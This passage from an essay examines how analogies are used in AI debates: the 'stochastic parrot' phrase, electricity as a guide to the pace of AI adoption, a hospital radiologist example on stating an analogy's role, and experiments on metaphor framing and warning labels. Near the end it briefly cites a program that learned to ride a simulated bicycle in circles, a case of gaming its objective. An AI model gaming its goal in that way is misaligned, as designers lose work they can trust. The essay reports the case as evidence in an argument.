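In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges avoids part of this mistake by treating the 2021 paper as two papers in one. Gyges accepts that one raises many valid ethical concerns, but calls the claim that models operate without any reference to meaning "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail". It is fair to call the claim irrelevant to what models will be able to do, but calling it completely wrong is a much stronger charge that capability results alone can't establish.

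In December 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". This can be read as a parity argument that if producing words from learned patterns rules out understanding, people don't understand anything either. Bender answers in the interview that people always experience form and meaning together, while a model's training data is only sequences of letters. This difference is relevant because her argument depends on it, but it shows only that people and models learn differently. The dispute is still over whether a model can get from the letters to the meaning.

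### What the phrase was meant to do

In the 2024 interview, Bender said the metaphor was meant "to make vivid" that language models handle only the form of language. She complained that people deeply invested in AI had turned it into a "caricature of the argument" and then into an insult. She also called it "just a description" and said it was true. These statements are consistent, because the parrot illustrates a claim that she believes for other reasons. She still defends that claim, and in 2026 she told El País that models only manipulate form.

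Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, gives a slightly different account in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). She describes people who reason that models produce fluent language, that humans associate fluent language with intelligence, and that models are therefore intelligent. She calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". On this account, the phrase is a reply to a bad argument that models are intelligent. It doesn't prove that they aren't, much less predict what they will fail to do.

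Manheim thinks this is a new justification. He agrees that treating AI as human is a problem and that the 2021 paper says so, but he says the point comes in the paragraph after the definition, not in the phrase itself. The paper supports Mitchell more than Manheim allows. The paragraphs just before the definition explain how readers supply meaning that isn't there, and the sentence containing the phrase begins, "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output". But Manheim is right that the definition makes a claim about the model as well as its readers.

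According to Manheim, Mitchell also says that whole AI systems, unlike bare language models, don't count as stochastic parrots. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio has likewise narrowed his use of the phrase. He announced in *on flocks* (2026) that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing systems of agents, and because he made the change openly, it isn't a motte-and-bailey shift.

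Bender comes closest to holding a strong and a safe position at once in Bender and Inie (2026), *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. Bender and Inie write that "even the most flawless execution of a task typically associated with intelligence" doesn't make a system intelligent, a claim that no test score could refute. But they also write that describing systems as human-like over-sells something that is "likely to under-deliver", which is a prediction. The two claims are compatible if "under-deliver" means that a chatbot won't be the friend or tutor its sellers promise. They would be harder to reconcile if it meant the system will fail at its tasks because it isn't intelligent.

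Nobody has shown that any of the original authors made a shift that meets the test. Bender made a strong claim about ability in 2024 and a claim that no result could refute in 2026, but there is no record of her using the second to escape a challenge to the first and then returning to the first. Mitchell's account is more modest than many people's use of the phrase, and much of it was already in the 2021 paper. The people cited here who borrowed the phrase haven't retreated either, and the step from "doesn't understand" to "can't" may often be ordinary hedge drift. The better criticism of Bender is that her reply to Schmidt claimed more than the argument from form and meaning could support, even in 2024.

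## Electricity and the pace of AI adoption

A model that can write software or prove theorems changes little until people put it to work, which can take a long time. Both hopeful and cautious writers have compared the spread of AI to that of electricity. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng turned the comparison into a slogan, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use it as evidence that AI will transform the economy over decades.

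Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu when he gave a talk called "AI is the New Electricity" at Stanford in January 2017. In the transcript on VoiceTube, he says that electricity transformed industry after industry a century ago and that he thinks "AI will now do the same". According to insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017), he gave this forecast because he thought AI had advanced far enough that "we see a clear path" for it to transform many industries. Neither the forecast nor his reason for it depends on the comparison with electricity, so he was using the comparison as an illustration rather than as evidence.

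So the slogan is best read as an illustration of how widely Ng expected AI to spread. It has no date and no definition of a transformation, so it would fit a change that took five years or fifty. Ng also thought people were wrong to fear that AI would replace them. According to Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, a write-up of the talk, his reason was that AI was "still extremely limited today" compared with human intelligence. That was a claim about AI in 2017, and the comparison with electricity isn't evidence for either that claim or the forecast. Nothing suggests that Ng ever claimed the comparison was more than an illustration and then retreated.

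### Why factories waited

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly added them to this arrangement. Under the "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shaft that drove several machines, so the building and the work changed little.

The big gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts, and they could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But these changes required a new factory, and most owners already had a working one.

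The owner's choice is easy to write down. Let *c* be the yearly cost of running the old plant, *e* the yearly cost of running an electric one, and *k* the yearly cost of paying for the new building. It makes sense to scrap a working plant only if

*e* + *k* < *c*

Suppose the old plant costs $100,000 a year to run, an electric one would cost $80,000, and the new building it needs would add $30,000 a year (the numbers are invented). The owner saves $10,000 a year by waiting. Once the old plant wears out, he has to pay for a building anyway, so he chooses the electric one. If plants last 40 years and wear out at a steady rate, half of them take 20 years to change over, even though every owner agrees that electricity is better.

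The real transition to electricity was slow too. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. By 1929, 45 years after an electric motor was first used in a factory (Devine 1983), the factory figure was about 78%. According to David and Wright, the productivity of labour and capital combined in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

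The delay had other causes besides old buildings. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour expensive, which gave owners another reason to reorganise. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, according to David, whom Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The length of the delay is therefore harder to apply to another technology, because part of it was due to wars, laws and prices unrelated to motors.

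### From factories to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's transformative effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". They say that AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications each move at their own speed. Their view is "guided by lessons from past technological revolutions", including how slowly people adopted earlier technologies.

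Narayanan and Kapoor are open about using electricity as evidence. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give factory electrification as the "historical analogy" for the claim that new technology spreads only when organisations and business models change. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, he says the last and slowest stage is for whole industries, and sometimes laws, to adapt, and again uses electrification as the example. Factories were slow to benefit from motors because they had to reorganise first. This link is what Bartha calls the prior association, and they think offices and hospitals will have to reorganise for AI in the same way.

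It is less clear that this supports "decades". David and Wright discussed the same comparison in 2003, when people were using it to predict how computers would affect productivity. They thought it had considerable value as a heuristic, and that it was fair to cite electricity as a reason not to be disappointed in computers yet. But they denied that it implied "anything whatsoever about the future pace" at which computers would spread, because that depended on decisions that companies and governments hadn't yet made. David had already warned in 1990 against taking the analogy too literally.

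By that standard, electrification shows that a very useful technology can take decades to pay off, and it suggests where to look for the cause. It can't show how many decades to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor would need more cases for that, and some exist. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, according to the IMF's magazine, which adds that steam, electricity and computing all required broad reorganisation (IMF 2025).

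Narayanan's slides also include a case from AI itself. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. The slides show projections that radiology will grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be any identified ability in which radiologists still beat AI. This case is better evidence about AI adoption than any factory example, but radiology is heavily regulated, and one profession can't establish what will happen in others.

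### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor say openly at the start of "AI as Normal Technology" that they call AI normal to describe today's AI, to predict how it will develop as far ahead as they can see, and to recommend how people should treat it. Each of these needs different support. Adoption figures can refute the prediction but not the recommendation, which might still be good advice if AI spread quickly.

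Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Part of their advice therefore depends on their forecast, and they can't defend that part as merely a recommendation if the forecast is wrong.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, answers common misunderstandings of the original essay. It states the core thesis that a long causal chain connects AI's abilities to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The guide calls this "almost tautological" for many readers and "a very weak claim". It also reports that the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, keeps asking what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. The guide declines to say, partly because its view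 is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

This looks a lot like a retreat to the motte. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in three years can agree that there is a chain between ability and impact but think it is a fast one. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes to the normal technology thesis, and elsewhere in the guide they write that the framework "predicts slow timelines". A reader who accepts the weak claim may therefore be counted as accepting the strong one. Shackel called this move "Motte, therefore Bailey".

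The charge still doesn't quite hold, because they never withdraw the forecast. When asked about 2027, they say it will look pretty much like 2025, which is a definite prediction. They also defend slow adoption in the same guide with new arguments and figures, so they aren't returning to the strong claim without support. The fairest criticism is that "very weak" poorly describes a thesis that includes decades of delay. Even if the meaning of "normal" shifts, they use the electricity comparison throughout as evidence that adoption will be slow.

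### No walls to knock down

The delay in the factories depended on *k*, the cost of the new building, but a hospital can start using a chatbot immediately through a web browser, without a new building. AI might also reduce the other costs of changing over, for example by rewriting a company's old software or training its staff. If *k* is close to zero, owners have no reason to wait for anything to wear out, and the main cause of the delay is gone. Unlike most of the differences that critics list between AI and earlier technologies, this one directly affects the inference.

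Japan's experience strengthens the objection. David and Wright write that Japanese industry began to electrify before it had finished mechanising. Many small workshops had no steam engine to replace, so their first powered machines ran on small electric motors. By 1930 industry had switched to electricity more completely in Japan than in the United States. New companies that build their work around AI from the start may be in the same position as those workshops, and could take business from older companies that are slow to reorganise.

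Narayanan and Kapoor agree that deployment is now almost instantaneous, whereas people who wanted the internet in the 1990s first had to buy an expensive computer. They also say they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies as a mere bias. But they think deployment is only one of many steps, and that removing it probably made the whole process only slightly faster. Users still have to learn what the tools are good for, companies have to change how they work, and legislators sometimes have to change the law. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century although everyone can see the drawbacks.

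On this argument, *k* in the formula includes more than the price of a building. For a hospital, it includes retraining nurses, checking answers and deciding who is liable when the system is wrong. That seems right for hospitals but much less so for software companies. Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the code the company merges suggests that a company with few old habits can reorganise quickly. So the economy as a whole might take decades to change, while a few industries change in a year or two.

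That would matter most if AI research were one of the fast industries. Scott Alexander, who popularised the term "motte and bailey" and co-wrote AI 2027, was surprised, in his reply to the essay, that it barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. In a footnote, though, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The concession is too important for a footnote, because it means they are too quick to say in the main text that the issue isn't a crux for them.

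Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to the label "normal technology", but it barely weakens the electricity comparison, which is only about how gradually the effects will arrive.

### "But AI is different"

People who expect rapid change also face the charge that they can dismiss any historical comparison. If a sceptic mentions electricity, they answer that superintelligence belongs in a different reference class, and if the sceptic points to a bottleneck, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. Because nobody has built the system yet, they can give it whatever features would make the next precedent irrelevant. If they do this every time, no record of slow adoption can count as evidence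 against their view.

History is a reasonable guide to how quickly people adopt a new technology, but a poor one to whether AI will eventually be able to do all intellectual work. Electricity, television and the telephone never became able to do that, but nobody had a plausible account of how they could, whereas there is a fairly clear account of how AI might. Their failure to replace lawyers is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI will.

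This answer concedes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's electricity argument, which is about adoption. "AI is different" is a legitimate reply when it identifies the feature that caused the delay and anyone can check whether AI lacks it, as with the point that a chatbot needs no new building. Saying that enough intelligence removes every bottleneck is too general to check in this way. Someone who expects AI to modernise air traffic control quickly should explain how it will get the new system past the regulators.

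Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. That's consistent, since the thesis is about AI's effects and not its abilities. But evidence about effects must then be able to count against their thesis, or they too have made it immune to evidence.

### Counting users and counting hours

Adoption figures seem to support both sides because they measure different things.

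| What it counts | Figure | A rough equivalent for electricity |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use generative AI | About 40% by 2025 | People who have used an electric light |
| US firms that use AI | From 18% to 22% in eight months, reported in August 2026 | Factories with at least one motor |
| US work hours that involve generative AI | 0.5% to 3.5% by 2025 | Share of factory power from motors |

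The figures for adults and hours come from Narayanan's slides. The two figures for firms come from responses to the same question in a US Census Bureau survey, as cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50% in less than five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half. But a firm counts as an AI user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one clerk who edits letters with it. David's figure measures the share of factory power that came from electric motors, and the closest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours spent using it. By that measure, AI adoption in 2025 was about as far along as factory electrification in 1899, or less.

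The slides also estimate that this use raises labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that people get 25% more done in the hours when they use AI. If companies reorganised and that gain doubled, productivity would rise without any new users. Factory productivity rose in this way when owners moved from group drive to unit drive, and counting users would not have shown the change.

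The best-known sign of rapid adoption is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work. They add that ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users a year later, which the chart "conveniently" leaves out. But their own figure goes only to about the beginning of 2024, more than a year and a half before they published the guide. They also don't say whether they are counting weekly or monthly users, and the two numbers are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

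Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about what people do with AI is stronger. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. Narayanan and Kapoor find this number depressing, but it doesn't entirely support their argument. They say elsewhere in the guide that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses the model automatically. One change to the product removed a barrier that had lasted nearly a year, and users didn't have to learn anything.

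### A forecast someone can check

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is easier to test than Ng's because they said what electricity was evidence for. Critics could ask whether AI has the feature that held factories back, look at Japan, and choose the statistic that corresponds to David's. Ng's slogan means only that AI will be important, so critics can't test it in these ways.

They could have made the test more precise. They describe "decades" as the median outcome without giving probabilities, and many surprising years could pass without contradicting a forecast that long. But electricity provides a rough standard. Its rise from 5% to 50% in 20 years works out to growth of about 12% a year. If AI's share of work hours was 3.5% in 2025, the same growth would take it to about 6% in 2030. David and Wright would rightly object that no law makes AI follow that curve, so a share of 10% in 2030 would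 prove little. But if a survey that year found AI in use during 40% of work hours, and those hours had become much more productive, it would be hard to keep citing factories as a guide to the pace of AI adoption.

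## Stating what an analogy is for

Critics could test Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast because the two had said what their comparison with electricity was evidence for. Most people who draw an analogy to AI could say what it is for in a sentence or two. Commenters under Barnett's post about AI analogies suggested habits of this kind, as did the compiler of an "analogy bank" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a collection of comparisons for explaining AI safety. Six habits, drawn from these suggestions and from disputes like the one over viruses, should make it harder to shift between illustration and evidence unnoticed. They may do much less to keep a vivid picture from swaying an audience, a problem that some psychology experiments help to explain.

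### Forgetting long division

Suppose the hospital wants an AI system to read its X-rays, with a doctor checking each result. Maria, a radiologist, objects. "People who use calculators forget how to do long division," she tells the town meeting. "Give us this system, and in five years none of us will be able to read an X-ray."

The easiest habit is to say what the comparison is for. Maria could say that calculators only illustrate what she means by losing a skill, or that what happened with calculators is part of her reason for expecting the same of doctors. Once she has said either, people will notice if she later switches to the other. But she may be wrong about her own reasons. If she calls the calculators an illustration but has no other support for "none of us", her label is false even if she means it sincerely.

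Maria should also name the likeness that her point depends on. The analogy bank requires this by storing each entry as "A is like B in that C". In her case, reading X-rays with the AI is like doing sums with a calculator in that the machine answers before the person has tried. Once she has said this, it's pointless to object that X-rays aren't numbers, though she could still be wrong that this likeness is what makes people lose a skill. Naming the likeness also makes a comparison less catchy, and the bank's author encourages users to rearrange the parts for more punch. Instead of saying that personal AGIs and personal nuclear weapons are both dangerous technologies, they can ask, "You wouldn't give everyone their own nuke, would you?" That question leaves out the likeness, which is what a listener needs to check.

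Maria can test how far her conclusion depends on the calculator analogy by deleting it and looking at the argument that remains. Skills fade without practice, and doctors who only check an AI's readings would get less practice. That supports the claim that doctors would lose some skill, but not that every doctor would lose all of it within five years. The result of this test means little unless Maria has said whether the analogy is an illustration or evidence. Deleting an illustration should not change a speaker's confidence, whereas deleting evidence should lower it by about as much as the speaker said the evidence was worth.

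One researcher in the comments, who wanted people to stop using analogies as arguments, faced a version of this test when another commenter replied that one of the researcher's own posts was full of them. The researcher answered that they were mostly shorthand, and that he or she could restate every one in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. Few speakers could do that, but anyone who can shows that the argument doesn't need the analogy.

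Another suggestion from the comments is to set a rival analogy beside your own and explain why yours is better, or where AI lies between the two. Chess players train with programs far stronger than they are and don't seem to forget how to play. The difference may be that a chess player chooses a move before checking it, while a calculator user never attempts the sum. Comparing the two helps Maria see what her prediction depends on and guards against choosing an analogy selectively, though it won't help if she picks a weak rival. The bank also repeats the advice to use many analogies so that no single one seems essential, but five that all favour the same conclusion could easily make an audience more confident than one would.

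If Maria wants to quote a base rate, she has to look for all the relevant cases. Suppose she finds 12 tools that took over a skill, and people's unaided skill clearly declined with 9 of them (the numbers are invented). The tool answered first in 8 cases, and skill declined in 7 of them. The person tried first in the other 4, and skill declined in 2. Looking for all the cases keeps her from quoting only calculators, but she still has to decide what counts as a similar tool, just as Ruth had to decide how much weight to give wild and domesticated animals. One commenter calls it "reference class tennis" when each side keeps answering with a different class, and says people who do this are still arguing by analogy. Another recommends trying several classes and reporting how much the estimate changes.

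Finally, Maria can say which difference would make her withdraw the comparison. If the hospital makes doctors write down their own reading before they see the AI's, the doctors will be more like chess players than calculator users. Saying this in advance makes it awkward for her to dismiss the difference later. It doesn't cover differences she hasn't thought of, but it does give the hospital something useful to do.

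### Maria's two versions

With these habits, Maria could offer the calculators as an illustration:

> Skills fade when people stop practising, and doctors who only check an AI's readings will get less practice. It's like long division, which most of us learned and few of us could do today. That comparison only illustrates my point. We can't tell from it how many doctors would lose the skill, or how fast, so I'd like the hospital to test us every year without the AI.

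Or she could offer them as evidence:

> I think there's about a 70% chance that in five years most of us will be noticeably worse at reading X-rays without the AI. I base this partly on calculators and seven other tools that answer before the user has tried. Skill declined with seven of the eight. Hospitals are different, so I give each case a quarter of the weight of a proper hospital trial. If we write down our own readings before seeing the AI's, the comparison no longer applies, and I'd say 50%.

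The 70% comes from the formula that estimated the chance of another failure after human evolution. Seven declines in eight cases, with each case counted as a quarter of a trial, give *s* = 1.75 and *n* = 2, so the probability is 2.75/4, or about 69%. For tools where the person tries first, *s* is 0.5 and *n* is 1, which gives 50%. Someone who started with a different opinion or weighted the cases differently would get other numbers, but could identify which assumption they disagreed with.

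Neither version includes the claim that no doctor will be able to read an X-ray. Maria had no support for that claim, and the original sentence made the lack of support hard to notice.

One commenter's rule of thumb is that people are free to use analogies but should treat them as weak evidence, overridden by models and reference classes. If the hospital tested its doctors before and after a year with the AI, the results should certainly count for more than Maria's calculator analogy. But the rule goes too far as a strict ranking, because a model can rest on guesses, and some analogies rest on equations of the same form that govern both of the things compared. Another commenter warned that arguments built on narrow observations of current AI can be just as unreliable as the analogies they are supposed to replace. It seems better to judge any argument by how well someone has checked the connection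 it relies on.

### Beasts and viruses

All this assumes that comparisons affect what people believe. The best-known experiments on this question are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher punishment, compared with 56% of the virus group. Most of the rest wanted to deal with causes such as poverty.

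An 18-point gap means that at least about one in six students would have answered differently after reading the other version. Yet when the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, most chose the statistics and only 3% chose the metaphor.

In a second experiment, a single word ("beast" or "virus") was enough to produce a similar gap. The word had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for it before reading a report without the metaphor. It also had no effect on which issue people wanted to investigate when it came in the report's last sentence instead of its first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret what follows. This is a reason to give the evidence about AI before the analogy, though not a strong one, since fewer than 200 people took part in the late-metaphor experiment.

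Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, when they asked people to choose from a list of solutions. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, couldn't reproduce it in four experiments, one with 253 Dutch participants and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and they tried removing other phrases that could suggest a beast or a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In the first two experiments, they asked for people's opinions before they read the report as well as after. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but the metaphor made no detectable difference.

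A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, arguing that one of the five solutions, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. People rated it as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. When the researchers reclassified it, they found a small effect in the expected direction in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. They also ran a new test with only two options, more street patrols or better education.

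| Experiment | People in the comparison | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, original report and classification | 350 | 52% | 58% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

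Reclassifying answers after seeing the results is risky, because researchers can often find a classification that suits them. Here they had a good reason, since a separate group of people had rated the options. But the direction of the effect depended on that decision. Under the old classification, the virus readers seemed to favor enforcement more. The test with two options avoids this problem. Its gap is less than half the original one, and if metaphors had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

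Comparisons probably have some effect on average, judging by evidence from other topics. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants, and found that metaphorical versions influenced beliefs and attitudes more than literal ones. The effect was larger when the metaphor shaped the whole approach to a subject than when it was in particular words. For example, a news report can treat an election as a race without any racing vocabulary, by discussing only who is ahead. If the same is true of AI, Barnett's unstated comparison with children, which nobody would think to label, might influence readers more than an open comparison with a lion cub.

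The effect doesn't appear in every study. In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* (2022), metaphorical wording affected how easy people found an argument to understand, but not how much they agreed with it. So a speaker can't just assume they know whether an analogy has misled an audience.

### "Is" and "is like"

One commenter under Barnett's post thought some of his ten examples were harmless because the speakers had softened them, so no one would take them literally. Russell had written that meeting advanced AI would be "sort of like" meeting aliens, and Wiblin had called his octopus "a little bit like" the problem of AI. But Yudkowsky had said outright that the AI "is an unseen actress".

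Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, came close to testing this. They translated the Addison report into German and told some readers that crime *is* a beast or a virus, and others that it *is like* one. Across the 115 people they analysed, this wording made no overall difference to the answers. The choice between beast and virus did matter in the "is" group but not in the "is like" group, as we would expect if softening helps. But each group had fewer than 60 people, and many of them gave mixed answers that the analysis left out, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

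None of these experiments used an AI analogy or told readers outright that a comparison was only an illustration, so they don't show whether a role label works on AI analogies. A direct test would give one group a text with an analogy and another group the same text with a role label added, then ask both how probable they think the claim about AI is. If an unlabelled analogy changed the answers of 8 readers in 100 and a label halved that, researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

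### What a warning can undo

Psychologists have studied a related problem with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated videos of things that never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, the video still influenced people who had been warned that it was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) likewise reports a modest benefit from a warning that appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. The benefit could be smaller in ordinary use, where people may overlook a warning.

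Applying these deepfake results to labels on analogies is itself an argument by analogy, and it is weak evidence. It depends on one similarity, that people in both cases keep an impression they know they should discount. The argument would fail if the videos influence viewers mainly because viewers doubt the warning, since readers have little reason to doubt an author who calls her own comparison an illustration. An illustration may also show something true, unlike a deepfake.

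In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labeling a post "AI-Generated" lowered people's belief in its claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27. If half of readers would otherwise have believed a claim, reductions of that size would leave about 44% and 39% believing it. A label that describes what is wrong with the content may therefore work better than one that describes only how it was made. By the same reasoning, "this gives us no reason to think AI will do it" might work better than "this is just an illustration", though this is a guess.

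Labelling can also have side effects. According to *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* (2022), warnings on some messages can make people assume that messages without them are accurate. If only careful writers label their illustrations, readers may come to treat every unlabelled comparison as a serious argument.

Results on fiction, which matter for stories like the one about Sable, are mixed. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (2017), Hartung, Withers and colleagues told some of their 1,742 participants that a short story was based on true events and others that it was fictional, and the label made no difference to how they read it. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018) found that watching a conspiracy-filled episode of *The X-Files* didn't make British or Belgian viewers believe more in conspiracies. Apparently, people can enjoy a persuasive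 story without accepting its message, even when it has no label.

Labeling an analogy as an illustration can help people hold the speaker to account, even if the label doesn't change the audience's impression. If Maria says that the calculators are only an illustration, Ben can ask what else supports her forecast, and he can quote her if she later treats them as proof. Barnett's added label gave his critics the same opening, whatever other readers took from his picture of the future. The experiments on metaphor bear only on whether a label protects the audience, and a better way to do that is probably to choose an analogy with fewer misleading associations.

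This also means a speaker can abuse a label. Someone who knows that a frightening comparison will persuade people anyway can call it an illustration, benefit from the effect and avoid blame. The deletion test is the best check on this because its result depends on the conclusion, not on what the speaker says about the analogy.

### What the rules might cost

One commenter on Barnett's post argued against more rules, saying that people who have to justify a form of argument, or risk disapproval for using it, mostly stop using it, even where it would have helped. Someone asked whether this is still a problem if the only acceptable forms are the valid ones. But no analogy is deductively valid, and neither is a forecast from an opinion poll, so that standard would rule out most reasoning about the future. Another commenter wondered how anyone could reason without analogies about something that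 doesn't exist yet.

The thread has an example of what a strict norm might suppress. Barnett had asked why people compare AI training to evolution rather than to what a person learns in a lifetime. A commenter thought about this for a few hours and came up with a new comparison, in which evolution corresponds to a researcher trying to align an AI. The commenter offered this as an example of progress by analogy.

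Barnett replied to such worries that he wanted people to use analogies less and more rigorously, not to abolish them. The six habits are even less restrictive, because they forbid nothing, but they take time. Maria can state an analogy's role in seconds, while a proper search for similar tools might take her weeks. It makes sense to ask more of people as their claims get stronger. Someone who is thinking aloud may only need to replace "must" with "may", as one commenter proposed, and treat the likeness as the start of an investigation. The commenter's example compared aligning an AI to steering a rocket. That comparison shouldn't convince anyone that humanity is doomed, but researchers can use it to find other control problems and look there for the assumption least likely to hold for AI. Someone who publishes a probability or asks for a law should be ready to go through all six habits.

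A more practical danger is that people will demand these habits only from their opponents. The analogy bank includes a promise to scrutinise analogies that express scepticism about AI risk, because they often seem poor and not in good faith. That impression may be accurate, but Barnett complained of this kind of selective criticism. If people enforce a norm on only one side, the other side's analogies will look better than they are.

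The remaining objection is that the public needs analogies. A commenter wrote that few people are good at abstract thinking and most need something concrete, so giving up analogies would be a losing strategy. Ruthenis challenged Barnett to produce an argument about AI risk that is vivid, short and clear to newcomers without using analogies, and doubted that one exists. Barnett answered that he shouldn't have to present a whole model of the problem to make a narrow point about analogies. That is fair, but his answer doesn't provide the argument Ruthenis asked for.

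Real cases can partly meet the need for a short, vivid example. The program that learned to ride its simulated bicycle in circles actually did something its designers didn't want, so nobody has to ask whether programs are enough like salesmen or chimpanzees for the comparison to hold. But the case shows only that such things happen. A campaigner who wants to say that they will probably end in disaster needs further evidence.

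Short messages may also be the worst place for a doubtful analogy. The bank's author warns of "idea inoculation", in which people who first hear a weak argument for an idea become resistant to better ones. To avoid this, the author tries to save analogies for long conversations, where there is time to answer the obvious objections. If Maria has to put her worry on a poster, where she can't answer objections, she can keep the calculator and ask the hospital to test its doctors every year, but she should leave out the claim that in five years none of them will be able to read an X-ray.
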